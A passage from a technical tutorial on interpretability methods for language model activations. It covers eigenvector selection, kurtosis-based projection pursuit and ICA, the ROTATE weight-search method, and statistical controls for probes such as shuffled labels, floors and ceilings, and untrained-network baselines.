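Even for smooth functions, a direction's share of the eigenvalue total can differ from the share of variance it explains. In the earlier table's row for a correlation of 0.5, the difference x₁ − x₂ has 25% of the eigenvalue total but explains 10% of the variance. Rescaling an input also changes its eigenvalue, so coordinates with very different scales should be standardised before their eigenvalues are compared.

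Prediction error on held-out examples is a better criterion for choosing how many directions to keep. The analyst projects the activations onto the top one, two, three or more eigenvectors, refits a flexible predictor on each set of projections, and compares the held-out errors. The analyst must estimate the directions from the training examples only, or the errors for larger numbers of directions will look too low. A common rule is to keep the smallest number of directions whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. With 100 test examples and an accuracy near 68%, the standard error is almost 5 percentage points, which is much too large to show whether a third direction helps.

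The refitted predictor has to be flexible enough to use the extra directions. If the target is the sign of x₁x₂, for example, logistic regression on both correct projections would still perform at chance, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that neither direction was worth keeping.

Another useful check is to estimate the directions on two separate halves of the data and see whether they span the same space. For r directions, agreement can be measured by summing the squared cosines between all pairs, one from each half, and dividing by r. The result is 1 for identical spaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Comparing individual eigenvectors is misleading. If one half gives x₁ and x₂ and the other gives their sum and difference, every cosine between the two sets has a magnitude of only 0.71, although the planes are identical and the measure is 4 × ½ ÷ 2 = 1. If agreement is high for two directions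 and falls when a third is added, the third is probably noise or has nearly the same eigenvalue as a fourth.

When the RFM was also the final predictor, Beaglehole and colleagues kept two directions per layer for HaluEval, AgentHarm and a truthfulness benchmark, three for the hallucination dataset FAVA, one for ToxicChat, and six for a task with six categories. On FAVA, three directions with an RFM as the final predictor and one direction with linear regression both gave 68.4%. The extra directions made no visible difference, though this comparison doesn't isolate their effect because the final predictors also differed.

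Researchers often steer with only the top eigenvector, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) likewise treats the RFM as one of five ways to extract concept vectors, alongside the mean difference, principal components and two kinds of regression. If the top two eigenvalues are close, the choice of vector is nearly arbitrary, and repeating the estimate on new prompts could give quite a different steering direction.

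Averaging several directions into one score does not avoid the problem. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores sentences for environmental, social and governance content, plots scores based on the mean of the top five concept vectors. A mean of eigenvectors depends on their signs, which are arbitrary until the analyst fixes them. Beaglehole and colleagues choose the sign that makes each projection correlate positively with the label. The mean also depends on how the eigenvectors are rotated within the space they span. In the x₁x₂ example, averaging x₁ and x₂ gives a score that tracks their sum, while averaging the sum and the difference gives a score that tracks x₁ alone. A predictor fitted to all the projections avoids this dependence if its form and penalty treat every rotation of the axes alike.

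## Searching for directions without labels

The estimators described so far all need a label for every example. An analyst who does not yet know what a layer encodes has no labels, and must instead decide what makes a direction interesting. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) scores a direction by the variance of the activations projected onto it, while projection pursuit usually scores it by how far the distribution of those projections is from a Gaussian. The two scores can rank the same directions in opposite orders.

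### Variance and kurtosis

PCA subtracts the average activation, computes the covariance matrix of what remains, and takes its eigenvectors. The first eigenvector is the direction with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Keeping the first k gives the k-dimensional linear summary with the smallest average squared error, so PCA is a good way to compress activations.

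Suppose a feature equals 3 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and the other 1,000 directions in the layer are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The feature's variance is 9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.09, so PCA ranks its direction last. Dropping that direction removes the whole feature but less than 0.01% of the total variance.

*Excess kurtosis* is the average fourth power of the standardised projection, minus 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero. The feature has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.30, so an active token lies 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth power of 9.95 is about 9,800. Since 1% of tokens are active, the average is 98 and the excess kurtosis is 95, which ranks the feature first. Changing the feature's size to 0.3 or 30 would not affect its excess kurtosis, but would change its variance by a factor of 100.

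For a feature that is either off or on at size 3, both scores depend on how often it is on:

| Share of tokens with the feature | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | −2 |
| 21% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 15 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 995 |

A high kurtosis is therefore largely a sign of rarity. A feature that is on half the time has the lowest possible kurtosis, so only a search for low values would find it. A feature that is on about 21% of the time has zero kurtosis, like a Gaussian, even though it takes only two values. Skewness, the average third power, would still distinguish it from a Gaussian.

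The high kurtosis also shows up only close to the right direction. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give a formula for a projection that mixes an informative direction with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. If the informative direction has variance v and excess kurtosis κ, and the projection is at an angle θ from it, the mixture has excess kurtosis κλ², where

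λ = v cos²θ / (v cos²θ + sin²θ)

is the informative share of the variance. For the 1% feature, the excess kurtosis falls from 95 to 52 at 10 degrees and to 0.6 at 45 degrees. If v were 1, it would still be 24 at 45 degrees. Rescaling all directions to variance 1 before searching makes such a feature much easier to find.

### Why most projections look Gaussian

*Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Weighted sums of many coordinates tend towards a Gaussian even if the coordinates are far from Gaussian.

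If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the projection along a unit vector u has excess kurtosis Σᵢ uᵢ⁴κᵢ, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of coordinate i. Suppose a layer has 1,000 such coordinates, each a rare feature with an excess kurtosis of 95. For a random direction, Σᵢ uᵢ⁴ is about 0.003, so the projection's excess kurtosis is about 0.28. Almost every projection of this layer would therefore look nearly Gaussian, even though every coordinate is a rare feature.

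A Gaussian histogram along a random direction gives little information about what a layer contains, but a strongly non-Gaussian histogram is unusual enough to be worth inspecting. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) credits the standard maxim of projection pursuit, that Gaussianity is noise, to Peter Huber's 1985 survey.

The theorem requires most data points to have similar lengths and most pairs to be nearly perpendicular. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions. When lengths vary a lot, most projections instead resemble a mixture of Gaussians with different spreads. For example, if all activations point in random directions but 1% of them are ten times as long as the rest, every direction has an excess kurtosis of about 73, even though the layer has no rare feature in any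 particular direction. Language models produce a few activations of extreme length, so an analyst who looks for unusual directions without checking activation lengths could mistake a property of a few tokens for a property of a direction.

### Non-Gaussian projections of pure noise

Most directions look Gaussian, but a search does not return a typical direction. It returns the best of all of them, and with too few samples the best one can look striking by chance. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out when this happens in data that contain no structure at all, namely independent Gaussian coordinates. Their answer depends on the ratio of the number of dimensions p to the number of samples n as both grow:

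- If p/n goes to infinity, some projection of the noise can approximate any distribution whatsoever.
- If p/n settles at a positive number, not every distribution is possible, but various non-Gaussian ones are.
- If p/n goes to zero, all projections look Gaussian.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a search can split pure noise into two perfectly separated groups, for the same reason that a probe can usually separate its training classes. Grozavescu and Girolami prove a version of this for data with a real signal. If the number of examples n is even and the noise has at least n − 1 dimensions, some direction perpendicular to the signal has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value, even though the true excess kurtosis along that direction is zero.

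Maximising kurtosis requires even more samples than these ratios suggest. If we project n points of Gaussian noise in d dimensions onto the direction of one of them, that point lands at about √d and the others follow a standard Gaussian, so the single point adds about d²/n to the average fourth power. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the excess kurtosis is about 82. This is consistent with the result of Bickel and colleagues, which concerns the distribution as a whole, because the histogram still looks Gaussian apart from one point. But a search that maximises kurtosis would choose this direction or one with even higher kurtosis. To avoid that, n must be much larger than d². With a million samples, the spurious excess kurtosis in this example is still about 1.

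An analyst can detect such directions by projecting new data onto them, because the projection of fresh noise has a kurtosis near zero. This check does not help find the right direction, however, and Grozavescu and Girolami found that sample splitting cannot fix a search over too many directions. Bickel and colleagues showed that the false structure disappears if the projection may use only a few of the p variables. This restriction would help if a few neurons carried the feature, but in a distributed representation it would exclude the direction the analyst wants.

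Grozavescu and Girolami also compared kurtosis with PCA on simulated data from two equally common groups with different means. The difference between the groups adds to the variance, which PCA can detect. In their analysis, halving the signal strength multiplies the number of samples that suffice by 16 for PCA and by 256 for the kurtosis search, even though they gave the kurtosis search a small subspace containing the signal. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, the kurtosis search needed a signal strength of 0.92 and PCA needed 2.20. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples, the kurtosis search needed 0.49 and PCA needed 0.22. Nobody can supply such a subspace for a language model's activations, so the result is mainly a warning that PCA can be the better method when the interesting direction also has a large variance.

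### Independent component analysis

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) extends the search from one non-Gaussian direction to a full set. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, place it among the linear methods, alongside PCA and projection pursuit. It assumes that the centred data have the form x = As, where the entries of s are independent variables called sources and A is an unknown matrix that mixes them. The analysis has three steps:

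1. *Centre* the data by subtracting the average.
2. *Whiten* them by multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Every direction then has variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. *Rotate* the axes until the projections onto them are as far from Gaussian as possible.

After whitening, only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) is left to find. The whitened data are z = Bs, with B = Σ^(−1/2)A. If the sources have variance 1, the covariance of z is BBᵀ. Whitening makes this the identity matrix, so the columns of B are perpendicular and have length one. PCA is enough to whiten the data, but it can't determine the rotation, because whitened data have the same variance in every direction.

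Non-Gaussianity identifies the rotation because mixing independent sources brings them closer to a Gaussian. If two sources each have an excess kurtosis of 95, a direction halfway between them has an excess kurtosis of 95 × (¼ + ¼) = 47.5. The argument fails for Gaussian sources because two independent Gaussians with variance 1 have the same joint distribution after any rotation. At most one source can therefore be Gaussian (Miettinen, 2015, *Independent Component Analysis*).

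With enough data, ICA can identify individual directions, apart from their order and signs, while a multi-index model identifies only the space they span. ICA can do this because it assumes that the sources are independent. Features of text rarely are (the word "deposit" and the topic of banking tend to occur together, for instance), so the components ICA finds in a real layer are at best an approximation.

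The most common algorithm, FastICA, repeats one update for each direction w in the whitened space:

w ← E[z h(w·z)] − E[h′(w·z)] w,

followed by rescaling w to length one. Here h is a nonlinear function of the analyst's choice. The first term is the linear estimator from supervised learning, with h(w·z) standing in for the label. If z were Gaussian, Stein's lemma would make the two terms equal and the update would be zero, so only non-Gaussian structure affects the result.

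With h(t) = t³, the update replaces each source's weight c in the current direction by κc³, where κ is the source's kurtosis. If w starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two sources of equal kurtosis, it is 37 degrees from the first source, and three updates bring it to within 0.03 degrees. FastICA also keeps the directions perpendicular to one another in the whitened space so that no two converge on the same source.

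### Outlier activations and row normalisation

Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. If one token in a million has a projection 100 standard deviations from the mean and the rest are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is about 98, slightly more than for the feature that is on for 1% of tokens. Hyvärinen's *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* showed that almost any error function can replace kurtosis, including ones that are robust to outliers. A common choice is the average of log cosh(w·z), which grows only linearly for large projections. The outlier changes this average by only 0.0001, while the average is 0.37 for a Gaussian and 0.10 for the 1% feature, so the feature still stands out.

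Even with this measure, Liu and Han (2026) found in *ICA Lens* that FastICA was slow on raw language model activations and often failed to converge. They collected one million residual-stream activations per layer from each of three small language models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base) and changed the usual procedure in three ways.

The first change was *row normalisation*, which divides every activation by its own length before centring and whitening. An activation a hundred times as long as the others then has no more influence than they do. Giving all the activations the same length also meets one of the conditions for the Gaussian baseline of Diaconis and Freedman. Row normalisation discards any information that the model encodes in an activation's length, but this loss is probably modest because transformers rescale the residual stream before each block is applied.

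Their second change was to relax the rule for accepting a fit. The standard rule requires every direction to have nearly stopped moving, so in a layer with hundreds of directions, a few that keep oscillating can make the whole fit fail. When a fit failed this rule, Liu and Han still accepted it if 95% of the directions had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. Of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, 2 passed the standard rule with raw activations and 8 with normalised ones. Under the relaxed rule, these numbers rose to 6 and 10.

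If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. In standard FastICA, asking for fewer components means keeping only the principal components with the most variance, so the feature with variance 0.09 would be discarded before the search for non-Gaussian directions began.

Convergence is not evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 activations in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, normalised fits converged in 9 of the 12 layers under the strict rule. Bickel and colleagues' results imply that even pure noise has non-Gaussian projections at that ratio of samples to dimensions.

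### What the components look like

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of their components with that of random directions and of directions from *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a trained model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, because a network may have more features than dimensions. Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computation. Liu and Han note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of them for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. They wanted a method that needed less computation for a first look at a layer.

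In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, sparse autoencoder directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA components had the highest. The ICA result mostly confirms that the algorithm worked, since ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. The sparse autoencoder result is more informative, because the autoencoders were not trained to find such directions.

The gap between the two methods is harder to interpret because the comparison used a different kind of direction for each. Liu and Han projected activations onto each autoencoder's *decoder* directions, which the autoencoder adds together to rebuild an activation. In the terms that Haufe and colleagues introduced for brain recordings, these are patterns, while the ICA directions in the comparison are filters. A projection onto a pattern picks up interference from every overlapping feature, which tends to lower the projection's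 kurtosis. ICA provides both kinds of direction, and Liu and Han used its filters to read activations and its patterns to change them.

Random directions are also a lenient baseline for the ICA components, and a fairer one would be the most extreme directions that a search can find in noise. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, d²/n is about 5.3 with a million samples, so a search for high kurtosis could reach an excess kurtosis of at least 5 with a direction that points at a single token. Liu and Han's fit with log cosh would not favour such a direction, and 43 of the 50 Gemma components in their annotation study had an excess kurtosis above 5, with several above 100. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain most of them.

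For that study, they drew 50 converged components at random from each model. An annotator looked at the tokens where each component was strongest, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts to test it. Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and 8 remained unclear. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a sentence about delaying a fight until a teammate was ready and 0.16 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

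A second annotator wrote further prompts to test the 127 high-confidence labels, and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. But this annotator saw each label before designing the tests, which makes agreement more likely. People are also good at finding patterns in lists of examples, so a useful control would be to count how many labels the same procedure produces for random directions or for components of an untrained network.

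### A bias towards words

Liu and Han measured how much text each component depends on. They took the tokens where a component was strongest and cut the preceding text, keeping only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. The *effective receptive field* is the average length at which the component first ranks among the 15 strongest again, with its original sign. Components with higher kurtosis had shorter receptive fields in all three models, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

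The GPT-2 component for the word "after", an extreme example, has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only the word itself. A component for geopolitical conflicts has 7.8, and one for the repetition of an earlier section header has 23 and needs nearly eight tokens. Exceptions include a Qwen component with an excess kurtosis of 184, which responds to a memorised string in computer code and usually needs more than eleven tokens.

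Rarity explains at least part of this correlation. A particular word may make up 0.3% of tokens, while a topic, once it comes up, can affect every token for several paragraphs. If features were simply on or off, a word on 0.3% of tokens would have an excess kurtosis of about 330, a topic on 5% would have 15, and a property of half of all text, such as being formal, would have −2. Ranking directions by kurtosis therefore puts single words first, even if other features matter more to the network's computation.

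The annotators' labels show the same tendency. Of the 143 components to which they assigned a type, 98 concerned a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Twenty concerned sentence-level patterns, and the other 25 were mostly about broader topics, position in the document or distant context. Components of the first kind are easy to label, which adds to the impression that kurtosis measures interpretability. A list of a component's strongest examples makes it obvious when the component responds to one word, but a component that depends on a whole paragraph may look meaningless in the same kind of list.

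ICA also finds directions that don't correspond to single words. A fit that keeps all the dimensions returns a complete set of directions, including some with low kurtosis. One GPT-2 component became active at "bank" in a sentence about a trip to withdraw money and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so it seems to track a financial context. Four Gemma components with an excess kurtosis below 5 also received high-confidence labels, including one for accusations of bad behaviour. An analyst who looks only at the top of a list sorted by kurtosis would miss these.

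### Comparison on benchmarks

Liu and Han also used SAEBench, a collection of tests, to check whether a few components are enough to predict a label. In one task, the label is whether a news article is world news. The test averages each component over an article, chooses the k components whose averages best separate world news from the rest, and trains a linear probe on those k averages. Across eight datasets, ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders in all three models and consistently better than PCA.

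The test shows that ICA concentrates the information about a label in fewer coordinates than PCA does. ICA does not retain more information, because a full set of principal components and a full set of independent components are two coordinate systems for the same space. A linear probe using every component could make the same predictions from either set. Concentration is what matters for finding readable directions, so the result supports choosing directions by non-Gaussianity rather than variance.

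Because the test averages over whole articles, it may favour word-level components. An article that mentions presidents, treaties and borders will raise the averages of several word detectors, and a probe can identify world news from those averages even if no single direction represents the topic. A method can therefore succeed on such a task even if it is strongly biased towards words.

A second test sets a class's most relevant components to zero and measures whether this hurts the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. ICA did better than public sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but the autoencoders matched or overtook it at larger numbers. An ICA basis has at most one component per dimension, so removing the same number of components affects a much larger share of it than of an autoencoder's dictionary. Liu and Han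 caution that the results depend on the test's settings, and they do not rely on it alone.

The two methods find partly different directions. The cosine between an annotated component and its closest sparse autoencoder direction ranged from 0.08 to 0.75, with a median of 0.42 to 0.44 depending on the model. The component for "after" had the median cosine in its model. Its closest autoencoder feature was the strongest feature on the same token, so directions with a moderate cosine can still behave very similarly.

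### The same search in a network's weights

Activations come from a sample of text, so searching them can't reveal a feature that never appears in the sample. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method that uses no text and searches for high kurtosis in a neuron's weights.

A language model predicts the next token by projecting the residual stream onto one vector for each token in its vocabulary. An analyst can apply the same projection to a neuron's output weights, which gives each token a score for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. The kurtosis of these scores is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near the average.

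Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that vocabulary kurtosis picks out neurons with a clear meaning. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote one concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so training must have produced it.

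Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. ROTATE tries to separate these as follows:

1. Start with the neuron's weight vector w and rotate it to a new vector v. (Strictly, the method uses a reflection, which worked as well.)
2. Adjust v by gradient descent to raise the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty on the angle between v and w.
3. Record v as one *vocabulary channel*, and exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores from later searches.
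4. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

Without the exclusion in step 3, nearly every repetition found the same channel. The method also has a problem with outliers. Some tokens rarely occur in training and end up with vectors of extreme length, and the search often converged on these *glitch tokens* until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded them in advance.

They tested the channels on 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel and wrote texts that matched the description and texts that did not. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching texts. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33–49% for sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons and 17–25% for a random baseline. FastICA applied to the weights did no better than chance, so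 it does not work on weights without changes.

For 20 Gemma neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's own ranking of the vocabulary. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for random tokens. They take this as evidence that the channels reveal concepts that the neuron's raw scores hide. It could also mean that the search tends to find groups of related tokens that would give high kurtosis for any starting vector. They also found that different random seeds lead to similar channels, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because every run used the same neuron and vocabulary. Starting from random vectors would be a more direct test.

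The pass rates support the first explanation, since descriptions of a neuron's channels predicted its responses two to three times as often as the random baseline. They also tried removing channels from the weights. Removing the channel that best matched an input drove the neuron's response to that input towards zero, while removing other channels left it almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had matched inputs to channels by the size of the projection, and removing the part of a weighted sum with the largest projection will usually have a large effect.

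ROTATE is deliberately more biased towards words than ICA is, because it measures kurtosis over tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss neurons that work with a token's position or adjust the model's confidence, since these act along directions that have little to do with any particular word.

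## Testing a direction against baselines and new data

A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.95 for truth even if its direction does not track truth. For instance, the probe may have memorised its training examples, or the true and false statements may differ enough in wording to be told apart by that alone. Each check below catches a different error.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples | The probe has memorised its training examples |
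| Shuffled or arbitrary labels | A search over layers, or the probe's own flexibility, produces the score |
| Random directions | Most directions in the layer would do nearly as well |
| A baseline that sees only the wording | The text predicts the label without the network |
| An untrained network | The input and the architecture produce the score without any learning |
| Data from a different task | The direction tracks something that accompanies the label in one dataset only |

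### Held-out examples and shuffled labels

Scoring a probe on new examples exposes memorisation, but a random split doesn't always provide new examples. TruthfulQA has both correct and incorrect answers to each question, so a random split can put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split. To check whether choosing the best layer had inflated their scores, they also made that choice on an inner split of the training data. This changed the AUROC by 0.005 for one model and 0.026 for another.

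An analyst who tries every layer and reports the best will usually score above the chance level of 0.5 even if no layer encodes the label. To measure this effect, the analyst shuffles the labels among the examples B times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layer. If k of the shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), the formula that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for such tests.

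*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests a truth direction in a small Qwen model against shuffled labels. The direction had a held-out AUROC of 0.938. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.588, and 5% of shuffles scored above 0.664. The real direction passes easily. A score of 0.65 would not have been significant at the 5% level, even though it looks well above chance.

### Arbitrary labels

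Shuffling breaks every link between input and label, but another control deliberately keeps the link between a word's identity and its label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. This also works on the test text, because the same words recur there.

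A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, but on the real tags only to 97.2%.

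Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Perhaps probes did well on the first layer because they could identify words more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because it gives a word such as "love" the same label whether it is used as a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity does not measure only the probe's capacity to memorise.

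It seems best to design the control around the shortcut the analyst suspects. Mehrafarin and Konstas used probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning leads to the right answer. They worried that a probe might only detect how far along the chain the activation was. For the control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any link to the question. At the layers they focused on, the real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA and 0.263 in Qwen, so position doesn't explain their success.

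### Random directions

In most layers, a random direction has an AUROC close to 0.5 on a label. It can score much higher if the two classes differ along an axis with very large variance. In a hypothetical layer with 4,096 dimensions, one axis has a within-class standard deviation of 100 and every other axis has 1. The class means are two standard deviations apart on the high-variance axis and equal on the rest, so the best direction has an AUROC of 0.92.

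A random unit vector has a typical weight of 1/64 on any one axis. Along such a vector, the class means differ by 200/64, or 3.1, and the standard deviation within a class is about 1.9. Once the analyst has chosen the sign, the AUROC is 0.88, nearly as high as for the best direction. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on this layer therefore separates the classes only slightly better than a typical random direction does.

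The comparison is fair only if each random direction gets its sign from the training data, as the probe does. Drawing the random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations makes the baseline stricter, because these directions tend to align with the axes along which the activations vary most.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

None of the checks so far would notice that a label is obvious from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score available from a restricted set of simple inputs, such as the wording of a statement. The *ceiling* is the best score available from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's share of it is

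U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a numerical target, the score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. A probe can score below the simple-input baseline because the network's activations may have lost information that those inputs contain. Such a score gives no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond the inputs.

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of several studies. Each network receives every study's estimate and sampling variance, and must infer how much the true effects vary between studies. The probe's target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, and the floor uses the sampling variances alone. When the test data changed so that sampling variance dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information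 about the variation between studies, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the headroom between floor and ceiling was 0.63/0.81 = 0.78 before the change and 0.31/0.38 = 0.82 after it, so the network was using the available information as well as before, despite the lower R².

Headroom can vanish because the input contains little information about the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling, or because the target hardly depends on that quantity, which raises the floor. The first was mostly the cause here. In both cases, the probe score is no longer informative about the computation of interest.

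Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models. For text, the floor is the score of a classifier trained on the same examples as the probe but shown only short sequences of letters or words. For Othello, the floor is based on a record of who placed each disc and ignores the rule that later moves flip discs. The ceiling for Othello is 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg set the ceiling to 1 in the other cases because it could not be estimated.

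| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |
| Othello discs as black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello discs as own or opponent's, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| A user's age group, from a conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
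| Truth, trained on city statements, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 and 0.99 | 0.92 and 0.98 |

Where there are two probe scores, the second is from a larger model. The last two rows have almost the same probe scores but should be interpreted very differently. The age probe was trained on conversations in which a language model played a user of a given age, and the wording alone predicts the age as well as the probe does, so the probe's score neither supports nor refutes the idea that the model represents its user. In the truth test, by contrast, a classifier that had learned all it could from the wording of statements about cities did no better than chance on negated statements about Spanish words.

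Wording can also explain a truth probe's high score. On statements of the form "x is larger than y", the floor within the dataset is 0.99, so a high score there is little evidence that the probe detects truth. The transfer test avoids this problem because wording learned from one dataset did not help on the other.

The shares are approximate. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share, while a realistic ceiling below 1 would raise the share. A floor of 0.50 rules out only wording as an explanation for the probe's score. The probe might still track how plausible the text is, which a classifier without any knowledge of the world cannot judge. Marks and Tegmark found that on the negated translations, truth and the probability that a language model gives the text have a correlation of −0.89. A probe that tracked plausibility should therefore have scored below chance on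 them, but this one scored 0.99. On the translations without "not", the correlation is 0.95, so a high score could come from tracking either truth or plausibility.

### An untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a neural network with random weights. The title refers to a similar test from 2009, in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

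The paper's sentiment example used BERT, a language model from 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes beat random guessing at every layer. But when the weights were redrawn at random 100 times, none of the trained layers was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. A probe can work even with random weights because they still give each word its own vector. An average over a sentence therefore carries information about its words, and the probe can learn that some words are typical of negative reviews.

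For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. For the coordinates of places, the baseline was a small Pythia model with its trained word embeddings kept and all later layers randomised. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The later trained layers were clearly above that baseline. Keeping the embeddings separates the information a network has about single words from what its later layers add. Randomising all the weights instead tests for any effect of training.

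The same control undermines a popular way to evaluate sparse autoencoders. An *automatic interpretability score* measures how well a language model can describe a feature. One model reads examples on which the feature is active and writes a description. A model then uses that description to judge whether the feature is active on highlighted words in other examples. If its judgments are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

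Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models. For the largest model, the two score curves overlapped across layers, while a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh noise stayed near chance. The scores distinguished trained from random versions better in the smallest models.

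A random transformer can pass because random layers preserve word identity, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens a feature responds to. In trained models, features responded to more tokens in later layers, but in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Most of the ICA components that Liu and Han labelled concerned a word or a surface form, so a confident label for such a component is weak evidence that the network learned anything.

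### Truth from one dataset to another

The remaining check is to apply a direction to data from a different task, and researchers have done this most thoroughly on directions that separate true statements from false ones. Language models may represent truth because texts that contain one true statement tend to contain others, so judging the first helps to predict the rest. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. The model quickly memorised individual facts, and after much more training it also learned to separate true from false along a linear direction.

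Part of Marks and Tegmark's original evidence was that probes transferred between datasets. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly.

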